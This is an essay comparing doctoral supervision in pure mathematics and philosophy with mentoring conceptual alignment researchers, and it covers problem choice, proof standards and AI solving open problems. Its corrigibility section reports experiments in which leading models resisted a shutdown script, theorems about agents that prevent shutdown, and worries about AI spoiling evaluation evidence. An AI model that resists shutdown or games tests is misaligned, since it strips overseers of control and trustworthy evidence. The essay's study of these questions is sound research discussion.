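# Doctoral supervision in pure mathematics and philosophy as a precedent for mentoring alignment theorists

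## What makes mathematics and philosophy a precedent for alignment theory?

A doctoral supervisor is an established academic who guides a student through a first large piece of original research. In a laboratory science, the student also learns from experiments, whose results do not depend on what the supervisor hoped for. Pure mathematics and most philosophy involve almost no experiments, so students have to learn largely from other people which problems matter, when a proof is complete and which arguments will hold up under criticism.

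AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of it is experimental work on existing systems. A smaller part, conceptual alignment research, relies on definition, argument and proof, with little or no experiment. People who mentor newcomers to conceptual research, often in programs far shorter than a doctorate, seem to face the same problem as doctoral supervisors in mathematics and philosophy, who have had much longer to work on it. So the two doctorates could serve as a precedent. This assumes that the work is similar and that the doctorates train researchers well, and either assumption could be wrong.

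### The parts of a doctorate

In both fields the student writes a thesis, a piece of original work, and then answers examiners' questions about it in an oral defense, which the British call a viva. A mathematics thesis can be quite short if it solves a hard problem, while one in a more discursive subject may run to 100,000 words, according to the *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) from QAA, the British agency for quality in higher education. American and British universities differ mainly in what they require before the thesis and in who judges it.

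An American mathematics student spends roughly the first two years on courses and qualifying examinations. New York University (NYU) starts with three-hour written papers in advanced calculus, complex variables and linear algebra, each at the level of a good undergraduate course. NYU's *Ph.D. Program in Mathematics* also requires an oral examination by the end of the second year, with one hour on five general topics and another on a more advanced subject that normally bears on the thesis. Brown University gave up written qualifying examinations in 1972 and relies on graded courses and a "topics examination". The student spends three or four months working through a reading list, mostly alone, then presents part of it for 45 minutes and takes questions for up to 45 more. Under Brown's *Graduate Program Handbook*, students must persuade a faculty member to supervise them, and most faculty members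 want to have seen a student's work first-hand before they agree.

British students begin research sooner than American students and submit written work at the points where Americans would sit an examination. A mathematics student on Oxford's doctorate, the DPhil, submits 25 to 50 pages by about the end of the fourth term, and two assessors read them and interview the student. A second review, no later than the ninth term, covers a chapter plan, a detailed presentation of some results and a timetable for finishing. The University of Oxford's *Transfer and Confirmation of Status*, updated in November 2026, also requires students to declare their use of generative AI with each submission.

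Philosophy follows the same national pattern. NYU's *Philosophy PhD* requires nine courses spread across the subject, competence in formal logic and a polished paper by the start of the third year. Students must also write a prospectus, a thesis plan of five to fifteen pages, and defend it orally before they write the thesis. The thesis may be a single long study or three outstanding papers, and the department expects students to finish within six years. Oxford philosophers typically arrive with a master's degree, and the University of Oxford's *DPhil in Philosophy* gives them three to four years to write 75,000 words. Individual sessions with the supervisor are infrequent, and the university puts the normal number at two a term.

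In the United States, a committee examines the thesis. NYU's mathematics panel has five members, including the student's supervisor, and the student presents to an audience that includes non-experts. In philosophy, the University of Pittsburgh's *Distribution/Course Work Requirements* put at least one reader from outside the department on the committee, but the student writes the thesis under the direction of the same people who later examine it. The British defense is held in private before two or three examiners, at least one of them from outside the university. They normally write separate reports beforehand, and the supervisor, as QAA describes the practice, may watch with permission but has no active part in the decision. A British thesis therefore has to convince people who did not help to make it, while American committees give more weight to those who did. These people know how the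 work came about, but they also have a stake in it.

### Knowledge and judgment

Examiners can test knowledge of theorems, definitions and published positions fairly directly. It is harder to test judgment, which is the ability to tell good problems, arguments and results from bad ones when no rule settles the matter. Mathematics departments are open about wanting it. Examiners in the NYU mathematics oral look for "maturity", which includes "some appreciation of what is natural and important, and what is artificial". The Brown University handbook quotes a 1972 statement in which a dean noted that students with satisfactory grades who had passed the preliminary examination had been refused the doctorate because they could not start independent research. These examples suggest that departments treat judgment as separate from knowledge, and that some have denied degrees for lack of it, but not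 that they know how to teach it.

The usual account of why judgment is hard to teach comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. He used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people show in practice but cannot fully put into words. *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge* (Ray, 2009) traces the best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", to Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension*. The standard example is riding a bicycle. To correct a tilt, the rider has to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but knowing this formula doesn't help anyone learn to ride. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) thought research worked in much the same way. In his view, no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and no firm rules govern how a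 proposed answer is verified or refuted.

Polanyi's evidence is strongest for simple cases. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock, yet when questioned they could not identify the syllables that preceded it. This is good evidence that people can learn a pattern they cannot state. To extend the claim to choosing a research problem, Polanyi relies on an analogy between discovery and perception, which he calls his "basic assumption".

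If the analogy holds, it raises a problem for supervision. Polanyi argued, in a passage that Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces, that an apprentice can pick up rules the master does not consciously know, but only by imitating the master to some extent uncritically. While learning this way, the apprentice absorbs both good and bad habits and cannot tell them apart. This is tolerable where something outside the relationship, such as a failed experiment or a broken proof, will later expose a bad habit. In a field with few such checks, a supervisor's mistakes could pass to students along with everything else.

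Ray complains that Polanyi says remarkably little about other people. The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger made other people central in *Situated Learning* (1991), which draws on studies of apprentices in several trades. Tailors' apprentices in Liberia, for instance, started with finishing work such as buttons and hems, and cut cloth only much later, after seeing many garments take shape. Lave and Wenger described learning as a gradual movement from the edge of a community's work toward its center. They called the early stage "legitimate peripheral participation", in which the newcomer does real but minor work and has a recognized right to be there. In a doctorate, the equivalents are seminars, reading groups and sessions where students present unfinished work. On this view, a good supervisor with no surrounding community would be a poor substitute for a department,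 however many hours the student and supervisor spent together.

### What conceptual alignment research is

*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divides the field into the two parts named in its title. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods can do most of the checking, so evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense but doesn't meet this definition, because mathematics and observation could test it. Carlsmith's usage is narrower than the one adopted above, which includes proofs. The wider sense fits better here because alignment theorists often state a definition, argue for it and prove something about it in the same paper.

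For an AI system not to resist being switched off, it must do more than shut down when told to, since a system could obey the off switch and also hide it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2024 that the system should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Under this definition, a system misbehaves if it discovers that its current task is about to cause a disaster and urges its operators to press the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown for this kind of reason. It also ties the requirement to specified circumstances, because the desirable behavior may differ between them.

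Other definitions require more. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists several requirements, including that any new agents the system builds will also accept correction. It also cites a 2023 proposal by Carey and Everitt, which requires the system to keep a human informed enough to know when to ask for shutdown, and requires the shutdown itself to do no harm. All these definitions are clear enough to work with, but they classify some cases differently.

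### Experiment, proof and objection

Researchers have run experiments on whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. In Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then added an explanation of how to comply to the strengthened instructions, and the three leading models they tested stopped resisting.

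These results are informative about the models and instructions tested, but whether a model that carries on because its instructions were unclear has "resisted" anything depends on the definition of resistance. As Thorstad points out, the experimenters also didn't put any model in a position to cause serious harm, and for good reason nobody will stage a real catastrophe as a test. Newer tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which aims to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, can widen the range of situations, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. A system might also behave well because it is being tested, and Carlsmith worries about AI systems that deliberately spoil the evidence about how they will act elsewhere. No present experiment could fully settle whether Thornley's definition, or any rival, is the right one.

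A proof that others can check is a different kind of feedback, and alignment theory has some. Thornley considers an agent with three options: leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability *g*; interfere so that the probability falls to *f*; or raise it to *h*. Call the agent's prospects *U* if the button stays unpressed and *P* if someone presses it. The options then amount to three gambles:

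- Leave: *U* with probability 1 − *g*, *P* with probability *g*
- Prevent: *U* with probability 1 − *f*, *P* with probability *f*, where *f* < *g*
- Press: *U* with probability 1 − *h*, *P* with probability *h*, where *h* > *g*

Suppose the agent prefers *U* to *P*. Thornley assumes that a higher chance of the preferred outcome is always better, so the agent ranks Prevent above Leave and Leave above Press. Thornley also assumes that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, so the tampering gives it no reason to avoid Prevent. Together with four more assumptions about rational preference and planning, these imply the theorem that such an agent will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers *P* to *U* will reliably choose Press.

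Anyone with the training can check the steps of a proof, and a theorem showing that an approach cannot work can save a researcher years of trying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a certain class of decision problems, an agent maximizing a single reward score cannot meet all five conditions for accepting correction that the paper takes from earlier work. The paper proposes using several separate scores instead, in strict order of priority, with the safety scores first.

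A proof cannot show that its own assumptions are true. In the "off-switch game", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed in 2017, an agent accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a human's preferences and is unsure what they are. This does not contradict Thornley, who starts from different assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the result presupposes an agent already trying to serve the human, which is itself a hard unsolved problem. That disagreement is no longer mathematical, because it concerns which assumptions describe the systems that people will actually build.

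In this kind of work, the only feedback is an objection that others find convincing. Thorstad begins his objection to Thornley's theorem with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. To explain why the dog obeys, Thorstad separates what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given a request. He then uses the distinction to ask how much the theorem implies about shutdown. The objection does not dispute any step of the proof. Readers have to decide whether the example exposes a gap between the theorem and the worry that prompted it, and they may well disagree.

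Mathematicians can use proof to settle most disputes about whether a result is correct, but not about whether it was worth proving. Philosophers work mainly with objections. Carlsmith rates the human record of evaluating this sort of research as "pretty weak", with persistent disagreement even among able people, but notes that philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers. Alignment theory draws on both fields, using proof to establish what follows from a definition and objections to test whether the definition is any good. Carlsmith also notes that as AI systems have become more capable, researchers have been able to test some ideas about deception and oversight that began as pure argument.

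The line between empirical and conceptual work is not sharp. A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought he had underrated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different published figures for how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters. More data alone does not resolve such a conflict; someone has to work out what each team was actually measuring. The shutdown experiments raise the same difficulty, so an alignment researcher who runs experiments still needs some of the theorist's judgment.

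### What a precedent has to show

Alignment theory's resemblance to mathematics and philosophy is a reason to look at how those older fields train people. The precedent has to pass three tests to be useful in practice to someone who mentors alignment theorists.

Mathematics and philosophy are a precedent only if their work resembles alignment theory in the respects that matter for training. A mathematician may study a definition because it leads to beautiful theorems, and a philosopher may spend a career on a question that nobody needs answered by a certain date. An alignment theorist wants a definition that fits real machines, including some not yet built, in time for it to be useful. Despite these differences, the precedent holds if alignment theory requires the same kind of judgment as the academic work.

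There also has to be evidence that the training works. The fact that many fine mathematicians had fine supervisors is weak evidence, because strong students and strong supervisors seek each other out. The students' success may therefore be a selection effect, resulting from who was chosen rather than what they were taught. Successful graduates are also a misleading sample, since some students leave without a degree. Better evidence would come from comparing similar students who had different training, or from following the same students when their circumstances changed for reasons unrelated to their talent.

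Finally, doctoral supervision is a useful precedent only if other programs can reproduce the causes of any success it has. A doctorate combines several years of paid time, a supervisor's attention, a community of other students, a body of settled results to learn from, and examiners who can reject a thesis. A mentoring program can easily copy the regular meetings with a supervisor, but this will achieve little if most of the benefit comes from the years of paid time or from the examiners.

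## How do mathematics students get a problem and learn to choose the next one?

A mathematics student usually begins a thesis with a question that somebody else supplied, and should finish the doctorate able to choose questions without help. The thesis question has to be open, meaning that nobody has answered it yet. Choosing well is largely a matter of judgment, and a bad choice can waste years of work. Newcomers to alignment theory also have to choose questions long before they can know whether the work will succeed.

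### Reading toward a problem

Supervisors commonly start a student on background reading. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who wrote *Notes for prospective PhD advisees* in 2018, chooses reading that suits both the student's preparation and the problems he has in mind. He warns that research means learning mathematics "in reverse". Undergraduates learn the foundations first, but a researcher often has to work through a result and then go back to learn the missing parts of the theory behind it. Kedlaya found this switch difficult as a student.

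Dusa McDuff, now a geometer, describes an extreme version of this experience in her contribution to *Advice to a Young Mathematician*, a chapter of the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*. In her last year of graduate study she went to Moscow, where the mathematician Gel'fand gave her a paper on the cohomology of the Lie algebra of vector fields on a manifold. She did not know what cohomology, a Lie algebra, a vector field or a manifold was.

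Three of the other contributors also give advice on reading. Peter Sarnak, who has supervised many doctoral students, tells them to read original papers alongside modern treatments, because later authors shorten the proofs until a newcomer can't see how anyone thought of them. Béla Bollobás recommends reading widely, but thinks it often unwise to read everything about an open problem before trying it. Other people's failed attempts are more useful once the student has thought hard and made no progress. Michael Atiyah wanted students to know a problem's history, including which methods had worked on similar problems and where those methods stopped working. This kind of reading teaches students theorems and shows them which questions earlier mathematicians thought worth asking.

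### The supervisor's offer

Most American supervisors give their students a first problem, though some run seminars on open questions or expect students to find even that one themselves. According to Kedlaya, the number theorist Hendrik Lenstra refuses to assign problems, claiming he can no more tell students what to work on than whom to marry. In Kedlaya's experience, relatively few students find a problem without any help. He keeps a list of questions that interest him in a few areas and discusses them with students to see whether one might suit. He also urges students to ask other mathematicians for problems, and several of his students have worked on a problem from someone else.

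An algebraic geometer at Columbia University has sometimes offered a student three problems and waited to see which one the student drifted toward. This supervisor would be delighted if students suggested their own, but believes the starting problem doesn't matter too much, since anyone who concentrates on one and works hard will find something interesting. On this view, offering problems mainly helps students get over the fear of starting on something they barely understand.

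Atiyah thought it always better for students to find their own problem than to get it "on a plate". In his view, someone who knows where a question came from and why people asked it is halfway to the answer. Yet he also repeats a story about J. E. Littlewood, who supposedly gave each research student a disguised version of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unproved statement about prime numbers, and told them only after six months. Littlewood thought students would not dare to attack so famous a problem if they recognized it. Atiyah concedes that the policy may not have produced a proof but credits it with "resilient and battle-hardened students". Such a story is less likely to include students who were not resilient, so it is weak evidence that the policy worked for most of them.

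Bollobás thinks students should bring problems they have found and like, and the supervisor should help judge them. An experienced supervisor has a fairly good idea of whether a problem is worth the effort, but does not yet know the student's strengths and taste. Students then practice choosing problems from the start, and the supervisor can catch their worst mistakes. Sarnak compares the supervisor to a coach, who encourages students, checks that their problems are interesting and makes sure they know the basic tools.

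All these accounts come from successful mathematicians describing what they do or recommend. Their practices vary widely, but the accounts can't show which works best, because a supervisor who refuses to suggest problems will tend to attract students who don't need suggestions.

### What makes a problem suitable for a beginner

The summer program at the University of Minnesota Duluth, which Joe Gallian founded in 1977, gives undergraduates something close to doctoral research. Each student spends nine weeks on an open problem, usually in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), and gives weekly progress talks. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) call the choice of problem the biggest decision in mentoring student research. They look for questions that are easy to motivate and need little background reading. They also prefer a paper with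 several open questions to a single conjecture that the student will either prove or not.

A beginner's problem should be open, and a capable newcomer should have a good chance of solving it in the time available. The supervisor must estimate that chance without knowing the solution. At least one other mathematician should care about the answer. There should also be smaller results along the way, so that a student who never solves the whole problem still has something to write up.

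Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, describes combinatorics papers as a good place to look for such problems. Authors often introduce a new quantity that naturally raises many questions, and they don't have a week or two to spend on each. Some of the questions are therefore probably not very hard, but a student who answers one has still solved an officially open problem, which is very encouraging.

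The conditions can conflict. Many supervisors assign problems they already more or less know how to solve, which makes success more likely. The Duluth organizers have avoided this because they think genuinely open problems build more independence. A problem can also produce a good thesis without leading to further research. McDuff wrote her thesis on von Neumann algebras, a specialized topic in analysis that did not connect with anything that had real meaning for her. When she finished, she could see no way forward in the field and knew almost nothing else.

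### What the supervisor gives up

In a laboratory science, a student's work usually advances the supervisor's own research, but mathematicians seldom publish thesis work jointly with the student, even when they have contributed a good deal to it. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) explained this custom to other disciplines in *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), noting that supervisors often give students problems they would otherwise solve, publish and get credit for themselves, and so end up with fewer papers.

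The AMS was concerned about young mathematicians, who need publications to win tenure (a permanent post). At most 3% of the supervisors of students who earned mathematics doctorates between mid-2003 and mid-2004 were untenured, although untenured mathematicians held 16% of the tenured and tenure-track posts in doctorate-granting departments. Authorship probably explains only part of this gap. Students may prefer established supervisors, and recent hires have had little time to see a student through to the degree.

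The custom may be loosening. In the 2005 version of the statement, the AMS wrote that there was "no tradition" of joint publication, and ten years later it called joint publication "uncommon". The new wording is only weak evidence that behavior has changed.

This arrangement is good for training in one respect, because supervisors who expect no paper from a thesis have less reason to hold a student to their own agenda and can more easily accept a change of topic. But when only the student's name appears on the work, readers can't tell how much of the judgment was the supervisor's.

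### First results, dead ends and changes of problem

Once students have a problem, they usually begin by simplifying it. Atiyah recommended working through special cases to find the essential difficulty. Bollobás thought time spent on the simplest cases was unlikely to be wasted, and told students to write down even very partial results, because people underestimate their progress and overestimate their memory. A special case may become the student's first theorem, and it also gives the supervisor an early sign of whether the problem is as hard as it looked.

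Long periods without progress are normal. Sarnak warns that mathematicians spend most of their time stuck, unless they are exceptionally talented or choose problems they already know how to solve. In his second year of research, Atiyah seriously doubted whether he could prove anything interesting. Jean-Pierre Serre, whom Atiyah considered perhaps the outstanding mathematician of that generation, told him that he too had once considered giving up. Such stories may comfort a student, but they come from people who stayed in mathematics. In interviews with thirteen established mathematicians, those who discussed being stuck spoke of frustration and danger and tried to avoid it, although some writers on mathematics education have called it an honorable state from which people learn.

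One way to cope is to work on several problems at once. Sarnak suggests a range, from problems just hard enough to be satisfying to the central unsolved ones. Bollobás recommends one "dream" problem alongside some worthwhile ones that the student has a good chance of solving. Kedlaya also favors more than one project, and doesn't mind if some of the work stays out of the thesis. Having several problems protects morale and makes students decide repeatedly which one deserves their effort.

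Sometimes the student has to change the question. Atiyah explained that a counterexample, a single case that shows a general claim to be false, can reveal that a problem was badly formulated. The mathematician may have overlooked a hidden assumption or tried to be too general, and must then fix the question before looking for a proof. Atiyah thought it an exaggeration, but partly true, to say that mathematicians rig their questions so that they can answer them. Sarnak knows of several people who tried to prove a widely believed statement and got nowhere until they seriously doubted it.

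Knowing when to stop is much harder. Atiyah estimated that nine out of ten of his promising ideas led nowhere. He often could not tell at the time, so he would go back to ideas he had abandoned. A student has seen few ideas fail and can easily mistake a difficult stretch for a dead end. A supervisor who has watched many projects succeed and fail can help most with this decision, and probably teaches more by explaining the reasons for the advice.

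### Choosing the next question

McDuff believes she most needed to learn how to ask good questions. After the trip to Moscow she moved from analysis to topology with little guidance, and was too afraid of appearing ignorant to ask much. She learned mostly by reading, and didn't realize how much depends on posing questions and trying out one's own naive ideas. She used to start in the middle of somebody else's complicated theory, but now recommends starting from the simplest questions and examples. Atiyah advised students to question everything they read or heard in a lecture, asking exactly when the result is true, whether there is a more natural proof, and what the most general setting is in which it holds. Students who do this regularly will at least have candidate problems of their own to show a supervisor.

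The thirteen mathematicians mentioned earlier give some idea of the skill that students are working toward. All were tenured men, mostly aged between 30 and 50, who worked in pure mathematics, including algebra, topology and analysis. Interviewers asked the first four how they started work on a problem. All four changed the subject to how they chose one, so the interviewers asked the other nine about that directly. None of the thirteen considered the choice trivial, and one called it "the hardest part" of the work.

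The mathematicians seldom gave personal interest as their only reason for choosing a problem, and also wanted one of the right difficulty. One man divided problems into those that are hopelessly hard, those that are solvable but largely uninteresting, and the very few that are both interesting and within reach. Almost all found new problems by continuing earlier work, and one had used the same main tool since his doctorate. This is somewhat at odds with Atiyah's advice to branch out soon after the thesis, and suggests that the first problem matters more than the Columbia geometer thinks. The same man avoided parts of a project that he was not good at. He would consult a specialist or "boss a PhD-student around to do it", which is less generous than the behaviour the AMS describes.

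The mathematicians interviewed gave great weight to the opinions of other mathematicians. The interviewers asked about several outside influences, including management, funding and possible applications, but only the interests and values of the mathematical community came up prominently in every interview. One man's supervisor had repeatedly told him to think about what interested other people, because otherwise nobody would take the time to understand his results. Another interviewee had worked on something for a long time before discovering that nobody cared about it. A third had shelved a line of research because he and his collaborator had trouble publishing it, though both found it very interesting.

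Some of this is career prudence, but peers' interest is also a sign that a problem is good, if those peers have good taste. Bollobás calls it a miracle that mathematicians seem to agree on what good mathematics is. If they do agree, students can learn what is worth doing by finding out what particular people want to know. This is riskier in alignment theory, where a problem that fascinates every theorist may still have no practical use.

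The interviews do not show that these criteria lead to success. Everyone interviewed already had tenure, and others may have chosen problems the same way and failed to get it.

### Gowers's experiment of May 2026

In spring 2026 Gowers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a large language model from OpenAI, on the kind of problem that supervisors like to give beginners. He took the questions from a paper by the mathematician Mel Nathanson and contributed no mathematical ideas of his own.

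The first question was about the "sumset" of a set of *k* whole numbers, which consists of all the different totals you can get by adding two of the numbers or adding one to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has a sumset of five members (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), while {0, 1, 3} has one of six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). The sumset has at least 2*k* − 1 members and at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2, and every size in between is possible. Nathanson had proved that whole numbers from 0 to 2^*k* − 1 are enough to produce every possible size, and asked whether anyone could lower that limit.

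For a set of 20 numbers, Nathanson's limit is a little over a million. In 17 minutes and 5 seconds, ChatGPT found a construction whose limit for a set of *k* numbers grows only in proportion to *k*², which is 400 when *k* is 20. No construction can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the largest sumset has about *k*²/2 members, which must all fit between zero and twice the largest number in the set. That number must therefore be at least about *k*²/4.

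The trick is to combine two kinds of set. A run of evenly spaced numbers has a small sumset because many pairs share the same total, while a Sidon set has the largest possible sumset because no two pairs do. A mixture of the two, with one extra number for fine adjustment, can have a sumset of any size in between. Gowers thinks that Nathanson's proof in effect does this, with the powers of 2 as its Sidon set. ChatGPT replaced the powers of 2, which double at every step, with a well-known kind of Sidon set whose numbers grow far more slowly. Gowers notes that this substitution is obvious only after someone has redescribed Nathanson's proof in these terms.

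Gowers then moved on to sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had spent the previous summer at Duluth working out which sumset sizes are possible for large sets. His constructions used series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which four copies of any term add up to the next. These coincidences let him control the size of the sumset, but the numbers grow exponentially. Through Gowers, Rajagopal asked ChatGPT whether sets of much smaller numbers could have similar sumsets. ChatGPT replaced each series with separate pairs, each containing a number and four times that number, and chose them so that few other coincidences occur. This keeps about half of the useful coincidences, and the numbers grow no faster than a fixed power of *k*.

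Rajagopal thought an earlier, weaker improvement was routine, but he called the idea behind this one original and clever. ChatGPT found it in less than an hour, and Rajagopal would have been proud to find it after a week or two of thought. Gowers judged the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", though not an amazing one, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. A doctoral student would have needed quite some time just to absorb those ideas.

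People still chose the questions. Nathanson thought the problem worth posing, Gowers picked it out, and Rajagopal asked about the smaller sets. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can solve problems of this kind once someone has found them, but it doesn't show how well AI would find them.

Gowers concluded that training beginners had become harder. A supervisor could once start a student on a fairly gentle problem, as long as nobody had solved it and somebody found it interesting. Now the student has to prove something that a language model can't. Since students can use the models too, they need to achieve with a model what it could not achieve alone. Gowers was unsure how far this applies beyond combinatorics. Researchers in combinatorics tend to start from a question and reason back from it, while those in other areas often start from a set of related ideas and see where it leads.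 The second approach requires telling interesting observations from uninteresting ones, and he did not know how good the models would be at that. He expected his remarks to be out of date within months.

### The supply of problems by December 2026

The Duluth organizers had a similar experience with a larger batch of problems. A month before their 2026 session, they gave ChatGPT 5.4 Pro twenty open problems they might have assigned to students. It settled eight with little more prompting than "keep trying". Defant and colleagues thought many of the solutions would have made excellent undergraduate or even doctoral papers. They set aside the problems on which ChatGPT had made substantial progress and assigned others, which were harder than usual. Slow progress on these frustrated some of the students. The organizers later wished they had not discarded problems so quickly, because a student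 could have used the AI solution as a starting point for further work.

Mathematicians were already solving old problems before this. Thomas Bloom maintains an online list of questions that Paul Erdős left behind. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although in some cases someone had only rediscovered an old solution. Bloom hoped that clearing away the obscure questions would leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. Such a list would suit an expert much better than a beginner.

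*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, an August 2026 survey of papers whose authors made substantial use of AI, lists 717 records of named open problems. Only 103 of these remained open, and another 93 were partially resolved. Mathematicians rarely write papers about problems they made no progress on, so these figures greatly overstate how often AI succeeds. They do show that using AI on open problems had become common.

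In a series of posts on 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that good open problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent a problem, such as finding a very remote digit of pi, but most invented problems lead to no insight, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from with known techniques. Tao (2026) compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but running short of drinking water.

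Supervisors can't simply move their students to problems that AI can't solve. In the same series, Tao observed that no clear line separates those problems from the ones it can solve, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because AI companies don't disclose their failures. He also thought that promising problems had become worth hiding, since even a rumor that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, admits that he advises students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work, and has seen trainees rush papers out for fear that others would publish first. If mathematicians stop talking about unfinished work, students will have fewer chances to hear what other people find interesting.

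Tao points out in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October 2026, that most problems at the current frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation. But beginners rarely start at the frontier. The problems that suited them best had short solutions that nobody had taken the time to look for, and AI has been especially good at finding such solutions.

In October 2026, a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, a branch of geometry with roots in mechanics, published *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* on the website Proofs and Prompts. They tell supervisors to check whether AI can quickly solve a proposed problem, just as they would check the recent literature. They expect thesis topics to become more open-ended, and they expect students who get technical help from AI to need more independence, creativity and breadth. They also insist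 that mathematicians must remain the only judges of which questions are important.

Duluth has already tried open-ended projects, with good results overall. Students explored the properties of recently defined objects and had to decide for themselves what to ask. One student's topic produced so many results that the organizers eventually had to ban new ones so that the student could start writing. These projects worked less well for students who preferred concrete goals. Defant and colleagues observed that AI gave poor advice about which directions to pursue. Some students chased unpromising conjectures that it had suggested, and others gave up too early because it had rated a problem difficult. A few succeeded in directions that it had called unpromising. This is slight evidence, from only ten students over one summer, and the finding may not hold for long. According to *Hostages* (2026),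 AI will probably be able to pose essentially new problems eventually.

### Is problem choice taught, or only selected for?

The Columbia geometer doubts that students can prepare for thesis work at all. On this view, research differs from ordinary problem solving because it takes creativity and an intuition for the right question, both of which are hard to learn and to teach. Other supervisors' experience is consistent with this. Gowers has often had students who just seemed to "get it" and needed no training. Sarnak's most brilliant students needed only a few vague suggestions before they found something better than what he had sent them to look for. When students like these go on to choose good problems, it may be a selection effect, and the supervisor's main contribution may have been to accept them.

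Some mathematicians do seem to learn how to choose problems. One of the thirteen mathematicians could tell whether he had a chance with a problem much faster than he could twenty years earlier. Twenty years is much longer than a doctorate, and he may have learned more from his own failures than from any teacher. McDuff's recollections suggest that a talented student can earn a doctorate without learning to ask good questions, and learn to ask them later. She thought a mentor would have helped with the difficulties of those years, but we can't tell from her career how much.

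Some mathematicians want departments to teach this skill explicitly. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, lists formulating questions and judging their significance and feasibility among the goals of a doctorate. Departments could assess this through an annotated bibliography, a thesis proposal or a report like those journal referees write. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, thinks students learn to tell interesting conjectures from dull ones through something like an apprenticeship, and argues that a finished thesis is no longer enough to prove that its author can do so. Both proposals are plausible, but neither paper includes evidence that students trained this way choose better problems.

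Some parts of choosing a problem are probably easier to teach than others. A student who predicts that a problem is solvable may find out within months whether they were right, and a student with several problems can make that prediction many times during a doctorate. Students learn what other mathematicians care about mostly through contact with them. But it can take many years to learn whether a question was important, and few students will get that feedback while they still have a supervisor, so the case for selecting students who already have good judgment, rather than trying to teach it, is strongest for judging importance.

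A fair test of the two methods would be to assign problems to some students, have similar students find their own, and compare what both groups chose to work on several years after the degree. Supervisors' memories are a poor substitute, because each supervisor has mainly seen one method used with the kind of student it attracts. Mentors in short alignment programs have even less evidence. If a newcomer leaves after a few months on the mentor's problem, the mentor may never see what the newcomer would have chosen next.

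## How do mathematics students learn what counts as a proof?

A student who thinks they have solved a thesis problem still has to write a proof that other mathematicians will accept. Hardly any published proof meets the definition in logic textbooks, which requires every statement to be an axiom, an assumption or a consequence of earlier statements under fixed rules. Authors skip steps that they expect readers to fill in, and a student has to learn which steps are safe to skip. Mathematicians call their field's standard of completeness and correctness "rigor". No rulebook states it in full, so writing a proof takes judgment, just as choosing a problem does.

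### The steps that authors leave out

To prove that a whole number *n* is a multiple of 3 whenever *n*² is, suppose *n* is not a multiple of 3. Then *n* is 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2 for some whole number *k*, and its square is either 3(3*k*² + 2*k*) + 1 or 3(3*k*² + 4*k* + 1) + 1. Neither is a multiple of 3, so *n*² can be a multiple of 3 only if *n* is.

Most readers would call this complete, although it doesn't show the algebra or explain why every whole number has the form 3*k*, 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2. In a research paper, a number theorist would probably just write that the result holds because 3 is prime. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, has to include the missing steps or cite earlier formal proofs that do.

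In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis distinguished steps an author has worked out but not written down from steps the author has never checked in detail. The two look the same on the page. For *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds get into print. A reader who trusts a published proof therefore relies partly on other people's checking.

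A cautious student might respond by leaving nothing out of the proof, but this makes the one difficult step harder to find among fifty routine ones. Experts checking whether the argument works will look for that step first.

### A student and a supervisor write a paper

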